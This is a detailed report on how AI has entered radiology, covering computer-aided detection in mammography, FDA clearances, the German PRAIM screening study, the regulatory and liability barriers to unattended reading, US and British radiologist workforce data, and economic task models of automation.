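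Few clinics used computer-aided detection software until Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65, started paying for it in 2001. That year radiologists used it on fewer than 5 percent of screening mammograms. With Medicare paying, they came to earn about $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2004 they were using it on 39 percent of Medicare's screening mammograms and by 2008 on 74 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds rapid growth in mammo CAD utilization*. Some accounts misdate the 74 percent figure to 2010, the year the analysis of Medicare's records, *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?*, came out.

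The early trials poorly predicted how the software would perform in clinics. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* summarizes the best-known study of its ordinary use, which Fenton, Taplin and colleagues published in 2007. They analyzed about 430,000 mammograms taken from 222,000 women between 1998 and 2002 at 43 clinics in three states. Seven of the clinics used computer-aided detection. Specificity was 90.2 percent without the software and 87.2 percent with it, or about 30 more false alarms per thousand healthy women. Biopsies rose by 19.7 percent, and the rate of cancer detection did not change. For each woman who had cancer, about 31 women had a suspicious result with the software, compared with about 24 without it.

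Seven clinics is a small sample, and their radiologists were new to the software. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, still expected the software to become increasingly important, and cited a newer study with favorable results. Most later results were unfavorable. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US research network, published several papers that linked the software to more callbacks, with fewer invasive cancers and more in-situ cancers found. Mousa also cites research in which the software led to about 10 percent more callbacks without finding more cancers, while a second human reader found more cancers and slightly reduced callbacks.

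Most clinics kept using the software despite these results, contrary to what *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2017) expected. Radiology Business reports that 91.4 percent of digital mammography facilities used it in 2008 and 92.3 percent in 2016. Medicare stopped paying extra for it in 2018.

Clinics took up a tool of doubtful value within a few years of Medicare starting to pay for it, and kept using it for most of a decade after researchers had found that it performed poorly. It is therefore hard to blame doctors' general reluctance to use software for the slower spread of the much better programs that followed, most of which clinics were not paid extra to use.

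### What the FDA has cleared and what radiologists use

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries after its September 4, 2026 update, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Of these, 60 date from 2016 or earlier and 335 from 2025. RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* counts 1,164 radiology devices among the 1,524 on the list at the end of March, or 76 percent. If that share has held, a little over 1,200 of the current entries are for radiology.

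Many of these products do not diagnose anything. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the most common type among the 211 devices the FDA added in July 2025 was software for processing and managing images, with 58 entries. The programs that do look for disease mostly cover a few conditions. Mousa writes that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of radiology models but only a minority of the scans that Americans have. Few products cover the spine, the thyroid or the blood vessels.

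Most of the programs still cover a single finding, so a radiologist who wanted help with a whole day's work would need dozens of them, and would get separate answers instead of a description of the image. Broader programs are starting to reach the market. In 2026 the FDA cleared Aidoc's triage program, which moves urgent scans up the radiologist's queue. The company built it on a foundation model, a large general model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

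The number of devices is a poor guide to how much good they do. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every AI device the FDA had authorized by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start, and only three had been studied for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The share linked to a prospective trial was lower in radiology than in medicine as a whole, at three of 1,059 devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. A search like this will miss trials that the registers do not clearly connect to a product, but even if there were several times as many trials, most devices would still not have been tested in one.

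Surveys of radiologists suggest that AI use is widespread but limited. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used AI in their practice at all. *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, a 2026 opinion article by Seth, still puts the share in the United States at roughly half. These figures include radiologists who use one stroke detector on a few scans a week as well as those who use software on every scan, and Mousa says that practices often use AI on only a small subset of their scans. In a 2025 survey, just 19 percent of respondents who had started trying or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. This figure reflects opinions about projects rather than measured accuracy, but it is much less enthusiastic than the benchmark papers.

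### PRAIM, the German screening study

Breast screening is again the exception, both in how much clinics use the software and in how well researchers have studied it. The Swedish trial randomly assigned women to screening with AI. PRAIM, a German study that Nature Medicine published in January 2025 as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, examined screening in which radiologists could choose whether to use AI.

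Between July 2021 and February 2023, 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 had mammograms at 12 sites in Germany's national program, and the researchers analyzed 461,818 of them. Two of the 119 participating radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard there. For each examination, radiologists could choose between their usual viewing software and a viewer from the Berlin company Vara with two AI features. One tagged 56.7 percent of examinations as clearly normal. The other, called the safety net, appeared only when a radiologist had judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal, and it then showed the suspicious spot and prompted the radiologist to review it.

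Computer-aided detection produced many marks, most of them false. In the AI group, by contrast, radiologists saw a safety-net alert in only 0.9 percent of examinations. They accepted about half of those alerts, and 204 women turned out to have cancer after the radiologist who received the alert had first judged their scans normal.

The researchers put an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the new viewer. Unexpectedly, some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then went back to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer couldn't zoom all four images at once. As a result, more of the harder cases, and so more of the cancers, ended up in the comparison group, and the researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan. They then estimated how likely each examination was to be in the AI group, given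 who read it and how the software had tagged it, and gave most weight to examinations that could plausibly have been in either group.

The table shows how much depends on this correction.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw count | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back, raw count | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women called back, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |
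| Invasive cancers found, corrected | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| In-situ cancers found, corrected | 1.4 | 0.8 |

After correction, the AI group had 17.6 percent more cancers found (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 percent) and slightly fewer callbacks. Before correction it had more callbacks, presumably because the radiologists who liked the new viewer also tended to call back more women. The correction seems sound, since PRAIM tested it on simulated data and on a made-up intervention with no effect, for which it found almost no effect. But no method can correct for a difference that nobody recorded, so a randomized trial like MASAI is stronger evidence, even though PRAIM had more than four times as many women.

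Overdiagnosis is also a greater concern in PRAIM, because more than half of the extra cancers were in situ and the small increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Vara, including its chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk.

The researchers then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7 percent and callbacks by 15 percent, while cancer detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the comparison group. Across both groups, radiologists found only 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations tagged normal, fewer than two in ten thousand.

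That last figure may make the software look better than it is. Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per ten thousand examinations tagged "normal" in the AI group and 2.3 in the comparison group. The difference is based on a few dozen cases and could be chance, but it could also mean that the tag made radiologists look less carefully. Cancers that everyone missed will show up only in the follow-up over two to three years.

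### From an accurate program to an unattended one

Even if a program read chest X-rays as accurately as a radiologist, that alone would not be enough for an American hospital to use it without a doctor checking its results.

The company would first need the FDA's authorization for that particular use. If the program only assisted a radiologist, the company could use the 510(k) route, which requires showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA usually decides within 90 days, and 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices authorized by the end of 2025 took this route, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. A program that worked alone would probably have no equivalent on the market, so its maker would have to use De Novo, the route for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, or premarket approval, which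 is for the riskiest devices and usually requires independent clinical evidence.

The standard for autonomous programs is also higher. Mousa explains that the maker has to show that the program will reject scans it cannot handle, such as blurry ones or those from an unfamiliar machine. In April 2018, IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, became the first autonomous diagnostic program that the FDA authorized in any field. It is only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and it needs two photographs of a set resolution. If the image is poor, it stops and refers the patient to an eye specialist. Such conditions are feasible to write for two photographs of one organ but much harder for a chest X-ray, which can show disease of the lungs, heart or bones, or a tube in the wrong place.

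In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring afterward, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It has been more welcoming to software that drafts reports. In June it gave its breakthrough designation to an Aidoc program that writes preliminary text for chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026), and in November it gave the same designation to a program from Harrison.ai. The designation gives a product priority in review but does not allow the company to sell it.

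Payment rules are another barrier to replacing radiologists with AI. Medicare splits the fee for a scan into a technical part, for the machine and the staff who run it, and a professional part, for a physician's interpretation and written report. Without a physician's reading, a hospital generally cannot bill for the professional part. It could still gain financially by not paying a radiologist, but only if another payment covers the software, and by mid-2024 Medicare had set a payment for only about ten AI devices. Even the $7 for computer-aided detection was paid on top of the radiologist's fee. Federal law also requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms.

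Someone must also be liable for the program's mistakes. Diagnostic errors lead to roughly a third of malpractice payouts in the United States, and radiologists are frequent defendants. Insurers fear a faulty program more than a careless radiologist because it can repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it. Mousa quotes standard contract language that covers only readings "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician". One insurer, Berkley, sells policies with what it calls an absolute AI exclusion. The maker of IDx-DR got around this by promising to reimburse clinics for damage from the program's errors, provided that they had followed the FDA's conditions exactly. A company could make the same promise for chest X-rays, but it would take on far more risk.

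Finally, the program has to stay accurate as medicine and software change. Mousa lists the need for a new approval after each retraining as another obstacle, though this is now less of a problem. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Guidance Eases Burden for AI-Enabled Medical Device Changes* (2025) reports that the FDA issued guidance in December 2024 to ease the review of changes to AI devices. When it first applies, a company can describe its planned updates and how it will test them, and then make them without a new application. By one industry count, the FDA cleared 295 AI devices in 2025, and 30 of them had such a plan.

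The hospital still has to check the software on its own patients, because a program's accuracy can change even if nobody alters the program. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a March 2026 study, tested Google's program on 115,973 stored mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The program found more cancers than the first human reader, with similar specificity. The researchers then connected it to 12 working sites, where it scored 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. The new mammograms differed enough from the old ones that the cutoff for flagging a mammogram needed resetting. A bad cutoff is a nuisance when a radiologist reads every mammogram, but if no radiologist did, it could lead to missed cancers that nobody learns about for a year or two.

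### The first programs to report alone

Two companies have regulatory clearance in Europe for software that does part of a radiologist's reading, and both attempt only the easiest cases. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a CE mark, which a medical device needs to be sold in the European Union, for a program that reports chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal. It sends every other X-ray to a radiologist.

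Vara received the equivalent certificate for mammograms in September 2026, a few weeks before Hinton's ten-year deadline. Its software can now report examinations it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist looking at them, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate covers only organized screening, so it excludes women who come in with a lump or other symptom. Vara says that around 97 percent of screening mammograms are normal, but PRAIM's software tagged well under two-thirds of them as clearly normal.

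Vara mostly credits the certificate to a monitoring system it built around the program. The system tracks each site's equipment, callbacks and cancer detection, and returns the site to full human reading if the numbers leave a set range. This is a sensible response to the drift that appeared in the British study, but it catches some errors sooner than others. A sudden change in the share of mammograms tagged normal shows up within days, but a rise in missed cancers shows up only when the women develop symptoms or return for their next screening.

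The evidence for the certificate is also less direct than the headline suggests. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that Vara cites PRAIM as the foundation, but PRAIM tested software alongside radiologists. PRAIM only calculated the effect of leaving normal examinations unread, which is the closest it came to the approved use. Vara has not named the body that assessed its application.

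The certificate permits unattended reading, but whether programs can use it depends on national guidelines, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara itself says that screening programs will not adopt it immediately. The company also says that more than half of Germany's organized screening runs on its assistive software, although The Next Web found that Vara's documents give different figures. If even the lower estimates are right, assistive AI was already normal in German breast screening when unattended AI became legal.

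### Whether hospitals could replace radiologists now

Mitchell Katz, a physician who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, thinks regulation is the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he told a forum in New York on March 25, 2026, if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that he proposed having AI read breast screening images first, with radiologists checking only the abnormal ones, and asked the other hospital chiefs on the panel why they should not press New York State to allow it. Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a small system with tight margins, said his proposal "would be a game-changer".

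David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center network, said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from the software his network uses is wrong only about three times in 10,000. Even a program that called every mammogram normal would be wrong only 50 or 60 times in 10,000, so three misses would be about one cancer in twenty, or a larger share if cancer is rarer among these women. That might still be better than a radiologist, since pairs of radiologists without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers in the Swedish trial. But the comparison is fair only if Lubarsky's figure includes cancers that were found in the months after screening.

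Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practices in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, which Katz used to run, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Seth argued more carefully that the job takes more than reading images, and that removing the radiologist also removes the person who is clearly responsible for a mistake. He added that the savings would be small, because radiologists' salaries make up less than 1 percent of hospital operating costs.

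Katz, Lubarsky and Scott run hospitals that pay for radiologists, and their critics are radiologists, so everyone here has something at stake. Seth also works for Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists. Suhail's claim is too strong for the clearest cases. If PRAIM's calculation is right, leaving the examinations the AI labelled normal unread would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group, far fewer than the number of extra cancers the safety net found. Those misses would harm women, as radiologists' misses do now, but there could well be fewer in total. Seth's point about cost is also weaker than it looks, because a hospital that cannot find a radiologist to hire would gain from shorter queues as well as from lower pay.

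Katz's plan nevertheless goes well beyond anything researchers have tested. Vara's program leaves mammograms it can't classify confidently to radiologists, and in PRAIM these were 43 percent of the total. If radiologists saw only the mammograms flagged as abnormal, as Katz proposed, the software would also decide the uncertain ones, where it makes more of its mistakes. The German results may not carry over to New York either. German radiologists call back about 4 percent of women, while the American clinics in Fenton's study gave false alarms to about 10 percent of healthy women. Two radiologists read each mammogram in Germany, but American clinics normally use one, so for many women the software would replace the only reader. Katz was also speaking of radiologists in general, most of whom spend much of their day on CT, MRI and other scans for which nobody has yet certified a program to work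 alone.

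## Radiologists' jobs, pay and workload since 2016

Hinton's remarks in 2016 implied that hospitals would soon need far fewer radiologists. Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists, their pay is higher, results take longer to arrive, and employers struggle to fill many jobs. The growth in numbers is modest, and estimates of it vary by source.

### How many radiologists there are

Christoph Herpfer, a University of Virginia economist who studies doctors' labor markets, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active US radiologists had grown by about 10 percent in ten years. Three sets of records are relevant to that figure, though none covers exactly those years.

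The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, the research arm of the American College of Radiology, found the fastest growth in the number of radiologists, 17.3 percent from 2014 to 2023. A Yale group used a federal file on the health workforce and found 12 percent growth, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) count rose only about 3 percent, from 27,719 in 2017 to 28,618 in 2024, according to two Becker's Hospital Review articles, *10 specialties with the most active physicians* and *How 1 million active US physicians break down across 52 specialties*.

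| Who counted | Years | Growth | Ten-year growth at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neiman Institute | 2014–2023 | 17.3% | 19% |
| Yale group | 2010–2022 | 12% | 10% |
| AAMC | 2017–2024 | 3% | 5% |

The AAMC's count is lower mainly because it uses the main specialty that each doctor reports and lists neuroradiologists and interventional radiologists separately. Becker's Hospital Review's *Active physicians per 100,000 people, ranked by specialty* gives 1.4 neuroradiologists and 1.2 interventional radiologists per 100,000 people. In a population of about 340 million, that is almost 9,000 doctors, which would bring the AAMC's total to about 37,500. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar total of 37,482 radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients in 2023. If more radiologists now list themselves under a subspecialty,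 the AAMC's main category will grow more slowly than the profession. Herpfer's 10 percent is therefore a reasonable middle estimate.

The 10 percent growth in the number of radiologists barely exceeds population growth. The Yale group found 11.1 radiologists per 100,000 people in 2010 and 11.5 in 2022, although the number of training places rose by 33 percent between 2010 and 2025. Part of the reason is that training takes years, so a place added in 2025 produces a radiologist in the 2030s. Radiologists have also been leaving practice at a higher rate. The American College of Radiology reports that 1.1 percent left in 2014, 2.0 percent in 2019 and 2.5 percent in 2022. At 2.5 percent, more than 900 leave every year, so most new radiologists replace someone who left.

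### Training places, vacancies and pay

American medical students get hospital training places, called residencies, through a national match each March. Mousa reports a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology places in 2025. AuntMinnie (2026) lists 1,239 for 2026, of which hospitals filled 98 percent. Hospitals filled a little over 93 percent of places across all specialties, according to NRMP (2026), which runs the match. Some news reports give larger totals for radiology because they include interventional radiology, whose doctors treat patients with image-guided procedures. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) gives a combined total of 1,478 places, up 5 percent in a year.

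Evidence on vacancies is weaker. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites RadBoard, a recruiting platform, which found 7,469 active job postings in May 2026, about a fifth of them more than 60 days old. Online postings can include duplicates, and no count from 2016 used the same method. The closest comparison is a study of the American College of Radiology's job board, which listed a little over 1,700 openings in the whole year from June 2014. In Radiology Business' *Private practice work makes up majority of radiology job openings*, Prabhakar and colleagues describe a market in which new graduates found it "challenging if not impossible" to get an ideal job. They list possible causes, including lower use of imaging, postponed retirements and billions of dollars in Medicare cuts. So Hinton made his forecast soon after a weak spell for the profession, and hiring then picked up. AuntMinnie's *ACR/RBMA workforce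 survey* describes a recent survey in which 67 percent of radiologists said their practices had too few staff.

Some reports of vacancies concern radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners and do not need a medical degree. Hinton's prediction was not about them, but a Fortune headline in November 2026 paired it with a shortage of 600 "imaging techs" in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, with Patrick O'Donnell, 2026) is about these technologists. The 600 is an estimate of how far the area's 2,920 technologists fall below the number expected for a labor market of its size.

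Radiologists earned an average of $520,000 in 2025, according to Mousa, over 48 percent more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Medscape survey that puts the 2025 average at $571,000, up 9 percent in a year, so the two figures probably describe successive years. US consumer prices rose by about a third over the decade, so the real gain on Mousa's figures is roughly 10 percent. The American College of Radiology calculates that payments to radiologists per patient from Medicare, the main public insurer, fell by 29.1 percent after inflation between 2005 and 2021, while the amount of imaging per patient rose by 13 percent. Medicare therefore did not drive the increase in pay, and the most likely reason for it is that employers are competing for scarce radiologists.

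### Caseload and waiting times

Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, citing the Journal of the American College of Radiology. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* (2025) describes a study in that journal that may be the source, although its numbers differ. The study covered more than 46 million examinations at about 170 US sites. Between 2018 and early 2024, the number of examinations rose by about 31 percent and the number of radiologists by nearly 24 percent. The average radiologist read 49.1 examinations a day at the start of that period and 49.4 at the end.

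The extra work therefore went mostly to extra radiologists, but it was unevenly spread. One quarter of the radiologists went from 56.6 examinations a day to 73.9, while another quarter went from nearly 79 to 54. The group whose load fell had started with the higher load, so the quarters seem to be based on how much each radiologist's caseload changed. Grouping them this way makes the contrast look sharper than grouping them by workload would.

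The 31 percent probably overstates national growth, because these sites were expanding practices. Their number of radiologists grew faster in six years than the Neiman Institute's national count did in nine. Many American practices have grown by absorbing others, and the average number of radiologists per practice rose from 9.7 in 2014 to 17.9 in 2023.

In Medicare's national records, the average time to interpret a scan rose from about 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 hours in 2023, and the time for CT scans roughly quadrupled, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits*. AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* reports a further rise of 33.4 percent in 2024, which implies an average of about six hours. Nearly all of the increase since 2014 came after 2022, when hospitals could already choose from hundreds of AI products.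 These waits are good evidence of a shortage because they do not depend on anyone's opinion about staffing.

### Britain's annual census

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026, is an annual survey to which every radiology department in Britain replied. It reports that the National Health Service (NHS) had the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultants, or fully qualified specialists, in permanent radiology posts. Their number had grown by an average of 3.9 percent a year since 2020, faster than any of the American counts, but the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, had grown by 5.9 percent a year.

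The College estimates that the country needs 2,313 more consultants, a shortfall of 32 percent. The College campaigns for more consultants, and its figure is a judgment about how many safe care requires, not a count of vacancies. In 2025, 38 percent of departments had a hiring freeze, twice the share of a year earlier. One radiologist who passed the final qualifying examinations in March 2025 found a job only in December, because hospitals kept canceling posts for lack of money. Meanwhile the NHS spent £362 million on outside companies, overtime and temporary doctors to get its scans read.

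The College's forecasts have missed too. An earlier one, reported in Clinical Services Journal's *NHS needs thousands more radiologists to keep patients safe*, projected a 44 percent shortfall in 2025, or 3,613 consultants, if nothing changed. That forecast was not simply wrong, because staffing did improve and the College has since revised its method. But the College's latest projection, a 40 percent shortfall by 2030, also warrants caution.

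### The 26 percent projection

Christensen and colleagues projected that the US would have 47,119 radiologists in 2055, 25.7 percent more than in 2023. This projected growth is sometimes quoted as 26 percent and is easy to mistake for growth since 2016. The researchers used Medicare's files to estimate how likely radiologists are to leave after a given number of years in practice, then added new entrants from the residency match. The 25.7 percent figure assumes that training places stop growing after 2024. The projected rise is 40.3 percent if places keep growing, and the 2055 total falls by about 3,100 if radiologists keep leaving at the rate seen since the pandemic.

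A companion study projected that demand for imaging would rise by 16.9 to 26.9 percent over the same period, depending on the type of scan. According to Applied Radiology's *Studies Shed Light on Future Radiologist Workforce Shortage*, the researchers concluded that the shortage would neither worsen much nor go away. Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055* found many in the profession unconvinced by any thirty-year forecast of their numbers. Their doubt is reasonable, because the researchers assumed that each person would go on having as many scans as now through three decades of AI.

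### What the numbers would have been without AI

During a shortage, headcount is a poor measure of demand for radiologists, because hospitals hire almost everyone who qualifies. The number of radiologists then depends mainly on how many training places existed six or more years earlier. If AI had cut the need for radiologists by 5 percent, the shortage would be slightly smaller but the headcount would look the same. Vacancies, pay and waiting times would reveal a fall in demand sooner, and in the United States all three suggest that demand has risen. However, these measures reflect the combined effect of AI and everything else that affects imaging.

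Limits on training are another influence. The number of radiology training places rose by 66 percent between 2002 and 2025, compared with 89 percent across all medical specialties, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* (2026). RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* attributes these limits to stagnant funding. In England, hospitals have to pay half the cost of each training post and sometimes turn posts down.

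Aging patients explain less of the shortage than people often suggest. The Neiman demand study's projections for population growth and aging alone amount to 0.5 to 0.75 percent more scans a year. Scans at the 170 American sites rose by almost 5 percent a year, and even allowing for practices that absorbed others, aging probably accounts for only a small part of that rise. In England, CT scans ordered in emergency departments doubled between 2016–17 and 2023–24 while visits per person stayed level, so doctors were ordering more scans per visit. The College suspects that some of these scans replaced an examination or a senior colleague's opinion. Wider insurance under the Affordable Care Act, which Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions, must have added patients, but the main expansion took effect in 2014, before Hinton's forecast.

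AI seems to have had little effect on workload so far. In the British census, 75 percent of departments use it, and over half use it to help interpret images. Nearly three-quarters of the departments that use it for images report no effect on workload. The flat American figure of 49 examinations a day fits this, although scans have become more complex. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, a study that modeled radiologists' hours task by task, concludes that growth in scanning will probably outweigh the hours AI saves. Many of those savings are estimates based on the author's experience, because reliable measurements did not exist. Faster reading may also lead doctors to order more scans, in which case AI has added some of the work. On the evidence up to 2025, the shortage would probably have been about as large without AI. The broader programs of 2026 are too new to have affected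 any of these figures.

### Whether the forecast put students off radiology

Hinton's prediction may have led some medical students to choose other fields. Surveys have found students who were put off radiology by AI, though in small numbers. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* reports a survey of 101 students in São Paulo. Of the 26 who had considered radiology, 18 no longer did, and 11 of those gave AI as the reason. Nearly two-thirds of all the students said they knew little about the technology. In *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a survey of 281 students, 9.6 percent said they would change their choice of specialty because of AI and another 33.8 percent said they might. Students interested in radiology were more hesitant than the others.

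These surveys recorded students' stated fears about AI in general, not the effect of Hinton's remark. Application figures are more reassuring. In Britain, applications per training place rose from about 4 in 2013 to 11 in 2025. In the United States, Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) estimates that only 67.2 percent of applicants won a radiology place in 2023, a very competitive year. That share rose to 81 percent in 2025, and the number of applicants fell again in 2026. Worry about newer AI may have contributed, but hospitals were also adding places. As long as applicants outnumber places, deterring some changes who becomes a radiologist but has almost no effect on how many do.

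### What following the advice would have done

Hospitals, unlike students, could have cut the supply of radiologists, but not quickly. Most students who matched in radiology in March 2017 had at least six years of training ahead of them and were ready for independent practice in about the summer of 2023. If American hospitals had offered no radiology places from that match onward and let existing trainees finish, the country would still have had as many qualified radiologists at Hinton's five-year deadline in October 2021 as it actually had, though fewer trainees to help them.

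The losses would have started two years later. Assuming 1,200 new radiologists a year, a round number between the 1,090 training places of 2010 and the 1,449 of 2025, the profession would be missing four years' worth by October 2026. That is about 4,800 doctors, or 13 percent of the 2023 total, which is more than the profession's growth over the decade. Each remaining radiologist would have to do about 15 percent more work to keep waits at their present length.

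If hospitals reopened training in the 2027 match, the first new radiologists would arrive in 2033, after ten years in which 12,000 would otherwise have joined the profession. Those still working would by then have to do nearly 50 percent more work. The AI program RADAR cut reading time for abdominal CT scans by more than 30 percent in its developers' test, but even that saving on every scan would fall well short of making that possible, because British consultants spend only about half their working time reading scans.

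## Economic models of why automating a task need not remove the job

Hinton argued that if software reads scans better than radiologists, hospitals will stop needing radiologists. Economists treat the need for radiologists as a separate question, because a job consists of many tasks. When software takes over one of them, the effect on employment depends on how much of the day that task filled, whether a cheaper or faster service attracts more demand, how quickly employers reorganize, and what happens to the tasks left to people.

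### The task model

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a set of tasks that firms assign to workers or machines. When machines take over tasks from people, demand for labor falls, which is the displacement effect. But production also gets cheaper, so firms may sell more and need more people for the tasks machines cannot do. Over time, new tasks also appear in which people do relatively better than machines, which the paper calls the reinstatement effect. Employment can rise or fall, depending on which effects are larger.

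In the model, workers do not necessarily gain from automation. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

According to MIT Sloan, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson counts 26 tasks in a radiologist's job and thinks machine learning is well suited to reading images but not to explaining results to a patient. But the number of tasks is a poor measure of how much work could be automated, since one task could fill most of the day.

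In October and November 2012, Deljit Dhanoa and colleagues at the University of British Columbia had a trained observer follow 14 staff radiologists at three Vancouver-area hospitals for about 154 hours (Yee 2013, *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*). The radiologists spent 36.4 percent of their time interpreting images and 12.7 percent planning how to carry out scans that other doctors had requested. They spent 43.8 percent supervising scans, performing procedures, teaching, attending meetings, consulting other doctors and caring for patients, and the rest was personal time.

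If those shares held everywhere, software that read every scan perfectly would remove at most 36 percent of the work for a given number of scans, a severe cut that would still leave most of the job.

### How much demand has to grow

Whether faster reading reduces the number of radiologists also depends on how many more scans doctors order. Let s be the share of a radiologist's time spent reading, g the fraction of reading time that software saves, and V the number of scans relative to today. The labor needed, relative to today, is then

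V × (1 − s × g)

If s = 0.36, as in the Vancouver study, and software halves reading time, so that g = 0.5, each scan needs 0.82 of the radiologist time it needed before. If doctors then order 25 percent more scans, the total radiologist time needed is 1.25 × 0.82 = 1.025 times what it was, a rise of 2.5 percent. Radiologists have more work than before if the number of scans grows by more than about 22 percent, since 1 ÷ 0.82 is about 1.22.

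The result is very different for a radiologist who does little except read scans. A commenter on Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work entirely from home, with almost no contact with patients and little with other doctors. The Vancouver study could not have included them, since it followed staff on daytime shifts inside hospitals. If we assume that a remote radiologist spends 90 percent of the day reading scans, the same software cuts working time per scan to 55 percent of what it was. The number of scans would have to grow by 82 percent to keep the workload the same. If it grew by 25 percent, the workload would shrink by 31 percent.

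The table gives the growth in scans that would keep the amount of work constant.

| Share of time spent reading | Software saves 30% of reading time | Software saves 50% | Software does all the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (Vancouver hospitals) | 12% | 22% | 56% |
| 50% (roughly the British consultants' share) | 18% | 33% | 100% |
| 90% (assumed remote reader) | 37% | 82% | 900% |

The 30 percent column is close to the saving RADAR's developers measured for abdominal CT. If scans grew by 5 percent a year, about the pace at the expanding American practices in the caseload study, they would take about four years to grow by 22 percent and about twelve to grow by 82 percent.

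The formula overstates the need for radiologists because it assumes that all their other work grows in step with the number of scans. That is reasonable for planning scans and for calls about results, but a department does not teach a quarter more residents because it performs a quarter more scans. If only reading time grew with volume, the labor needed would be (1 − s) + V × s × (1 − g). In the hospital example this is 0.64 + 1.25 × 0.18 = 0.865, so the department would need 13.5 percent less labor, and scans would have to double for it to need as much labor as before. The true figure lies somewhere between the two calculations, so the 2.5 percent gain from the first could easily be a loss.

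### The move from film to digital images

Economists call demand elastic when a fall in price brings a more than proportional rise in the quantity people buy. Shorter waits can have the same effect as lower prices. If demand is elastic enough, making a service more efficient increases the total work that goes into it. This effect is known as the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who described it in coal use.

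Radiology's move from film to digital images was an earlier test of this idea. From the 1990s, hospitals adopted picture archiving and communication systems (PACS), which store scans digitally and show them on any connected screen. Mousa cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital in which radiologists became 27 percent more productive on plain X-rays and 98 percent more productive on CT within a year of giving up film. In hospitals that made the change, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients sent home from the emergency department, and from 84 hours to 35 for those admitted.

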